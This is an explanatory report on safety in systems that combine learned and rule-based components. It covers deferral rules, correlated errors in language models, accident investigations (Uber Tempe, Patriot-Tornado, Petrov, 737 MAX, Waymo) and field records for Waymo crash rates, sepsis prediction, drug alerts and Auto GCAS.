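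Waymo's posts explain the design but give no figures for how often a hint changes the car's path or how often the validation layer rejects one, so they can't show how much each part adds to safety. Waymo's claim that single-network systems fail to meet its safety standard also deserves some caution. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with its long head start. Understanding AI suggests that rivals such as Tesla and Wayve may differ from Waymo less than any of them admits.

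### Does the fast component know when it is unsure?

A deferral rule based on confidence fails when the fast component assigns high confidence to wrong answers. Suppose an error does 50 times as much harm as a deferral, so the system defers when confidence is below 98 per cent. If the recogniser assigns 99 per cent confidence to a group of cases but is right about only 90 per cent of them, the system never defers them, although acting on them has five times the expected harm of deferring.

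*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. One is *ambiguity*, as when a distant figure could be riding or walking. The classifier will often give the two classes similar probabilities, so low confidence is a useful sign of ambiguity. The other is *novelty*, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. The classifier has learned nothing about such inputs and may give a wrong label a very high probability. A separate detector can look for novel inputs by comparing each input with the training data before classification, but it can't detect ambiguity because it doesn't use the classifier's output. Salay and Czarnecki list fast detection of novel inputs as a key limitation of their design.

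Some language models are also poor at detecting when they can't answer a question correctly. Suppose a system defers only when the model declines to answer. Out of 1,000 questions the model can't answer correctly, one that guesses on 60 per cent would defer 400 and get 600 wrong, while one that guesses on 5 per cent would defer 950 and get 50 wrong. The guessing rate doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it would have got right, which matters if deferral takes a lot of time or computing power.

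A more capable model won't necessarily defer more reliably. On the medical questions with missing images, GPT-4o mostly declined to answer, while newer and generally more accurate models guessed.

Training and testing methods are one cause of guessing. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026) describes a study with OpenAI, published in *Nature*, which found that tests almost always penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore can't lower the model's score and may raise it. The researchers suggest telling the model how its answers will be scored. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *w*. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, a guess is worthwhile only if *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* is positive. The model should therefore follow Chow's rule and answer when *p* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With *w* =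 0 it should always guess, but with *w* = 9 it should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

### Do the two components fail independently?

If the fast component is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and the slow one on 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.5 per cent. Independence was already a doubtful assumption for conventional software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

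Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the joint error rate. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ (here probabilities of being wrong) and the correlation between errors is ρ, both components are wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the fast component is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the slow one in 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5 per cent, so the slow component is also wrong in about a quarter of the cases the fast one gets wrong, instead of one in 20. In the worst case, the fast component makes every mistake the slow one makes, and both are wrong in 5 per cent of cases.

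Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations in 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' individual accuracy mattered at least as much as their diversity.

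Other comparisons of language models found similar patterns:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

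Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that both are right. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The same check could catch two components that each accept "this person is riding" and "this person is walking beside the bicycle". It misses a shared error if both components consistently accept only the wrong claim.

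These experiments paired language models with each other. The weaknesses of a recogniser and a rule-based reasoner may well differ more. For example, two language models found most of the diagnoses that DXplain had missed. But that advantage shrinks if the reasoner gets its facts from the recogniser. If a network misses a bicycle's wheels and reports "no wheels" with high confidence, a reasoner using this report will probably conclude that the person is walking. In Salay and Czarnecki's design, the reasoner can send further queries, but fast classifiers answer them from the same normalised image, so a fault in the normaliser could affect every answer. A lidar measurement of the bicycle's shape would be more independent of the camera network, although heavy rain could still degrade both.

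## Incident reports from cars, aircraft and air defence

Real accidents and near misses can include failures that nobody thought to stage in a simulator or track test, and investigators can sometimes trace a decision from the sensors to the action. The failure may be in recognition, if the system misidentifies something, or in a rule, if the rule gives the wrong result from correct facts. It may be in a premise, if a false reading or assumption enters a rule that would otherwise work. Or it may be in the handover, if the system relies on a person or another program that can't act in time. Several of the best-documented incidents involve more than one of these failures.

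### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. Herzberg was not at a crosswalk, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

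| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
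| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the labels to predict where objects would go. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from measured movement and only while the label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so each time it relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history of moving towards the car's lane.

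At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that steering would no longer work and that avoiding her would require braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the rules allowed maximum braking only to prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

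The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic brakes to avoid possible radar interference. In a later track test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

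Going by the NTSB's figures, better rules could probably have prevented the crash even with the same wrong labels. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits. The label "bicycle" was partly right by then, and a line through Herzberg's earlier positions would have led into the car's path. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h.

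Uber's software could label an object "other" when the object fit none of the named categories, but instead of slowing the car, it assumed that the object would not move.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence that the new version would handle other unusual road users, because Uber knew which case it had to handle.

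### A Patriot battery, 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both crew members. The battery's software classified radar tracks by explicit criteria, such as a target's flight profile and whether it answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence that a Royal Air Force board of inquiry established:

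1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.
2. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query, but the Tornado did not reply. Its equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the crew did not know about it.
3. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards it.
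4. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement permitted.

The board found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. It also criticised the rules of engagement and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

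The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic. They had not loaded the codes for a second type of friend-or-foe query, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. FlightGlobal cites a separate US Central Command report that described the operators as newly trained. The British board considered them fully trained, but on generic threats rather than false alarms. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

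The main failure appears to be in the rule. The radar had measured the flight path, and the Tornado had indeed not replied. But the rule treated the missing reply as a sign of an enemy. In terms of abduction, the software's list of hypotheses left out the true one, a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, which would also fail to reply.

Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every anti-radiation missile. If one flight in 100 has faulty friend-or-foe equipment, and one in ten of those matches the missile profile, the battery will get one false alarm for every real missile. Narrowing the criteria so that only one in 100 of the faulty flights matches would reduce this to one false alarm for every ten missiles. But the battery might then miss a real missile, which could kill its crew.

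### A Soviet false alarm, 1983

A person can catch a machine's mistake if they have reason to doubt the machine. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

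The failure was in recognition, and the handover to a person worked. Petrov reasoned by abduction, asking which hypothesis better explained a report of only five missiles. Suppose the alarm alone made an attack and a false alarm equally likely. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms would show so few, the probability of an attack falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Petrov was much less sure, and later put the odds at about even.

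Petrov's conclusion depended on the assumption that an American first strike would be large. A small first strike against Soviet commanders would have looked much like the false alarm, and the same reasoning would then have been disastrous. The evidence is also thinner than for the other incidents, since much of the story comes from what Petrov and other officers said years later. Still, his situation differed from the Patriot crew's in ways that designers can control. He could consult a second type of sensor and was willing to disbelieve the first, while the Patriot crew had only their own display and had been trained to trust it.

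### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX had a control program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) was too high. Every 737 MAX had two sensors for this angle, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one (House Transportation Committee, 2020).

In October 2018, maintenance staff in Bali replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair company had miscalibrated the replacement, so its readings were off by 21 degrees. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reports that on the next flight, to Jakarta, a stall warning started after take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric control of the tail, then flew on, adjusting the tail by hand. After landing, they reported some malfunctions but did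 not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the electric control.

The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. At one point the left sensor showed the nose angled 18 degrees up relative to the airflow, while the right sensor showed it 3 degrees down. MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it with a switch on his controls, but did not tell the first officer how often he had to do this. When the first officer took over, he did not counter it enough. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, false readings from the same type of sensor led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157.

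Engineers had raised the problem in advance. The House Transportation Committee quotes an email from December 2015 in which a Boeing employee who did certification work for the regulator asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing approved changes that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. That June, an employee asked what would happen if the angle data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used data from at least two sensors and could act only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

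Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a malfunction. It had recorded that a test pilot typically reacted to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds, and that a delay of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. But the flight manuals did not mention MCAS, and a software error had disabled the warning that the two sensors disagreed. KNKT found that several simultaneous alerts made the real problem hard to identify.

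The main technical failure was a false premise, the reading that the aircraft's angle of attack was too high. MCAS contained no trained recogniser, and it correctly applied its rule to that reading. Even if the program had been proved to follow the rule, the aircraft would still have crashed. The handover then failed because the design relied on pilots to correct a program they had not heard of.

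If two sensors differ by 21 degrees, at least one of them is wrong, and the program can stay off even though it can't tell which. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. A program that uses one sensor will act on a false reading that often. A program that requires agreement will switch itself off on about two flights in 100,000, but will act on a false reading only if both sensors are wrong in the same way. That should be very rare, unless the same workshop has miscalibrated both. After the crashes, Boeing began changing MCAS to use both sensors.

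### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at unlit traffic lights and others in the middle of intersections, so drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

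Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it has made the safest choice. The blackout led to so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

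On this account, recognition and the traffic rule both worked, but the handover to staff failed. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. If requests even slightly exceed what staff can handle, long delays soon follow. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Staffing for an average day would not prevent this, because a blackout causes many cars to request confirmation at the same time.

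Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise told Fortune that this seemed to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed other possibilities: the blackout might have cut wireless communication, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Stranded taxis also blocked one another, so answering requests in the order they arrived might not have cleared the road.

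Waymo's later statement about the backlog makes overload the most likely main cause, but it does not rule out the other problems. Waymo plans to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross unlit junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next blackout, though probably not after an earthquake, when cars could send requests for many other reasons.

### Waymo's closed lanes, police officers and school buses, 2026

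On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two incidents behind the order. Three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 and put workers at risk. On Interstate 280, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a moving or stationary blockade. The department said the construction-zone incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. The company replied that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

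Eight days after the ban, Waymo filed two safety recalls, which for a driverless car usually means a software change. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

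Waymo has said that a vision-language model helps its cars interpret officers' hand signals, but it is unclear from the company's description of the collision whether that model failed. The car may have discarded the officer's instruction when it could no longer see the officer, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. It may equally have kept following an instruction that the officer had since changed. The first fault calls for a longer memory and the second for a shorter one.

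The same month, federal regulators asked whether a software update from late 2025 had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update, and that the new inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Almost a year had passed since the update, so most of the violations could fall in that period even if each encounter with a bus had become safer.

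"Stop for a school bus with flashing red lights" is a simple traffic rule. If Waymo's software contains that rule, the cars may have failed to detect the lights or to link them to the bus. If the cars instead learned to stop from examples, there may be no explicit rule to inspect.

### Rates, near misses and undisclosed causes

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but most trips probably did not involve anyone crossing with a bicycle, so the system's failure rate in such encounters was probably higher than one in 50,000. It could have been one in five or one in 500, depending on how many encounters there were. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch of road over 24 hours, probably more than usual because of a nearby musical event. The count does not show how many people had crossed in front of a test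 car.

An accident is also weak evidence of how often the same component prevented harm. Uber's one-second delay helped cause Herzberg's death, but it may have prevented needless emergency stops on other trips, and some of those stops could have led to rear-end collisions. Waymo's confirmation requests blocked streets during the blackout, but on ordinary days they may have stopped cars from crossing unsafely. To judge whether such a rule is worth keeping, a developer needs to count both the harm it causes and the harm it prevents.

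People who back up automated systems are especially likely to look bad in accident reports. If an operator catches 99 of every 100 dangerous failures, all the accidents will come from the remaining one, so every report will describe an operator who did not intervene. Reports of near misses could correct this impression, but near misses often go unreported. KNKT concluded that the Lion Air flight on which the crew had overcome MCAS was a serious incident that required investigation, but nobody opened an investigation before the same aircraft took off again the next morning.

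Reports also differ in how they assign causes. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause in Tempe and put Uber's safety failings second. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash chronologically and deliberately did not rank them. A database that recorded only the NTSB's probable cause would count the Tempe crash as human error and omit the rule that discarded Herzberg's positions. Investigators can also disagree about whether a design complied with the rules. KNKT said that relying on a single sensor had met all certification requirements, given Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots, while the House committee said it had violated one.

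The precision of any diagnosis depends on what the company discloses. Uber gave investigators the car's recorded data, so the car's labels can be traced to within a tenth of a second. Smith has urged Waymo to explain after each incident what happened and why, including what it does not yet know. It is unclear from the public accounts of the Highway 101 incident whether the cars failed to detect the cones and barriers, detected them but did not infer that the lane was closed, or inferred this and drove in anyway.

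## Records of systems in routine use

Measuring how often a system fails requires a record of many ordinary trips, patients or flights, preferably with a comparison group. Accident reports rarely show the failure rate. For learned systems, two of the largest records come from Waymo's cars and from software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Rule-based systems in wide use include drug-interaction warnings and a program that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground.

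### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. That is about 182 crashes instead of an expected 1,023, including crashes that other people caused. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash:

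| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo calculates the human rate in three steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
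2. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them never reach the police.

The third step raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The main result does not depend on this correction, because Waymo does not apply it to crashes in which an airbag inflates, and these also fell by 82 per cent.

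The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the results for individual cities. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, rather than raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports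 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two analyses agree on injuries, which is good evidence that the reduction is real, although both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures include crashes without injuries, so they are not directly comparable with Waymo's own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also notes that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, which Waymo's cars did not use during the study. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so if the human figures included freeway driving, the comparison would have understated Waymo's advantage on city streets.

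Another limitation is that a crash involving an empty car can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The comparison also includes human drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. No equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers exists, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

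Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. Its total mileage is still slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed in a test with no deaths. The total also combines every software version Waymo has used, so it is only indirect evidence about the current version.

### How a low crash rate can hide repeated errors

Suppose Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles and wrongly pass it one time in 20. Over 271 million miles, they would have committed about 270 violations. If one violation in 100 injured someone, this fault would have caused about three of the 182 injury crashes. Removing it would increase the overall reduction by only 0.3 percentage points.

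Most violations would not appear in the crash statistics, because nobody was hurt. The comparison also covers only city streets, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes behind one of Waymo's November recalls. Nearly half of the overall reduction comes from crashes between vehicles at junctions, a common situation in which people often make mistakes. A car can do much better than people there, do much worse in a rare situation, and still have an excellent average. Seven pedestrian crashes are also too few to show whether people wheeling bicycles are at unusual risk.

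### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model's AUC was 0.63 (chance is 0.5), while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and flagged nearly one patient in five, of whom only 12 per cent had sepsis.

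Epic trained the model to predict sepsis at the time doctors recognised it, and its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so the order is a shortcut that predicts the diagnosis but comes too late to be a useful warning.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Three evaluations from 2026 used broadly similar definitions of sepsis:

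- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in use at four health systems.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at Tufts Medicine, with a version that nobody had trained on local patients.

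| Evaluation | Patient visits | Cases flagged in advance | Patients flagged per true case | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 4 to 8 | 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 82% | 9 | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 62% | 7 | 2 hours |

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second was more accurate at every site and threshold. But their figure of 60 per cent excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42 per cent of cases there.

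Counting patients also understates the number of alerts. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient many times. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues counted 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when they counted patients.

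Hospitals can mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute a later, useful alert. The simulation covered one health system and an untuned model, but its result is a good reason to test a muting rule before using it.

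It is also harder to establish whether a patient had sepsis than whether a car crashed. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. Depending on the definition, between 6 and 11 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The usual research definition requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition and then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model's introduction, which suggests that this effect was small.

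Some rival models have better published accuracy. Wong and colleagues name three, including Duke University's Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Sepsis Watch in another health system's emergency departments. But accuracy figures from different patients are hard to compare, and accurate warnings don't necessarily save lives. One hospital study found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after the introduction of alerts from Epic's first model, but Dutta and colleagues point out that staff may have been diagnosing milder cases by then.

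### Drug-interaction alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software usually checks it against the patient's other drugs and a database of dangerous pairs. The software follows a simple rule: if the patient takes drug A and the doctor prescribes drug B, show a warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of these warnings on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

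An override does not prove that the alert was false. The two drugs may interact, but the doctor may have chosen a low dose or planned extra blood tests. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons clinicians gave. The rule is valid but lacks exceptions that the doctor knows about, an everyday case of McCarthy's qualification problem.

An override also does not prove that the doctor considered the warning. Clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts may start dismissing all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, so the studies probably used different standards of appropriateness. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a separate systematic review, also describes the effect on patients as unproven.

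### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre. In effect, this is the Simplex architecture with a pilot in place of the learned controller.

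*Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, probably an earlier count. The laboratory also says that ground collisions caused 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these collisions.

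There is no comparison group, so counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is easy to accept if the pilot was unconscious, but less so if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

Needless activations matter because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. There appears to be no public count of needless activations. The system's spread to more aircraft is indirect evidence that pilots tolerate it. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon add it to its F-16s.

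### False alarms, missed cases and upkeep

| System | False alarms | Missed cases | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars (mainly learned) | No public count of needless stops | About 182 injury crashes, whoever caused them | Retraining, maps and recalls |
| Epic's second sepsis model (learned) | 3 to 8 patients per true case | 18% to 40% of scored cases | Local training and a local threshold |
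| Drug-interaction alerts (rules) | Unknown, but clinicians override about 80% | No reliable count | Editing the list of drug pairs |
| Auto GCAS (rules) | No public count | No public count | Terrain maps and adaptation to each aircraft |

Whether a system uses rules or learning does not seem to determine how many false alarms it gives. Drug alerts and Auto GCAS both follow explicit rules, but Auto GCAS can measure nearly everything its rule requires, while a drug database contains little of what a doctor knows about the patient. The sepsis model has far more information about each patient than a drug-pair rule does, but it has to predict a rare event. If 3 per cent of patients develop sepsis, a model that catches 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others produces more than five false alarms for each true one.

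Missed cases are harder to count for rule-based drug alerts than for the sepsis model. If a dangerous drug pair is not in the database, the system gives no alert, so the omission does not appear in statistics on how often doctors override alerts. Researchers can find the sepsis cases the model missed by checking every patient's later records, although the count depends on how sepsis is defined.

Learning reduces the work of writing rules but adds the work of setting thresholds, updating models and testing them. The threshold score needed to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first model, nearly three years after the second came out. Waymo uses another AI system, the Waymo Critic,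 to search millions of miles of driving a week for undesirable behaviour, and engineers then retrain the models and test them again. Common improvements to drug alerts are removing less serious interactions and accounting for a patient's laboratory results, which makes the rules more useful but also more numerous.

### Who gets the credit, and who has the data

Waymo's crash rate depends on its recogniser, planner, validation layer, maps, remote staff and choice of where to operate, so it doesn't measure how many crashes any one of them prevented. Waymo could estimate this for the validation layer by simulating what would have happened if its cars had followed the paths the layer rejected. Auto GCAS is easier to assess because it intervenes only at the last moment, so investigators can examine each intervention separately.

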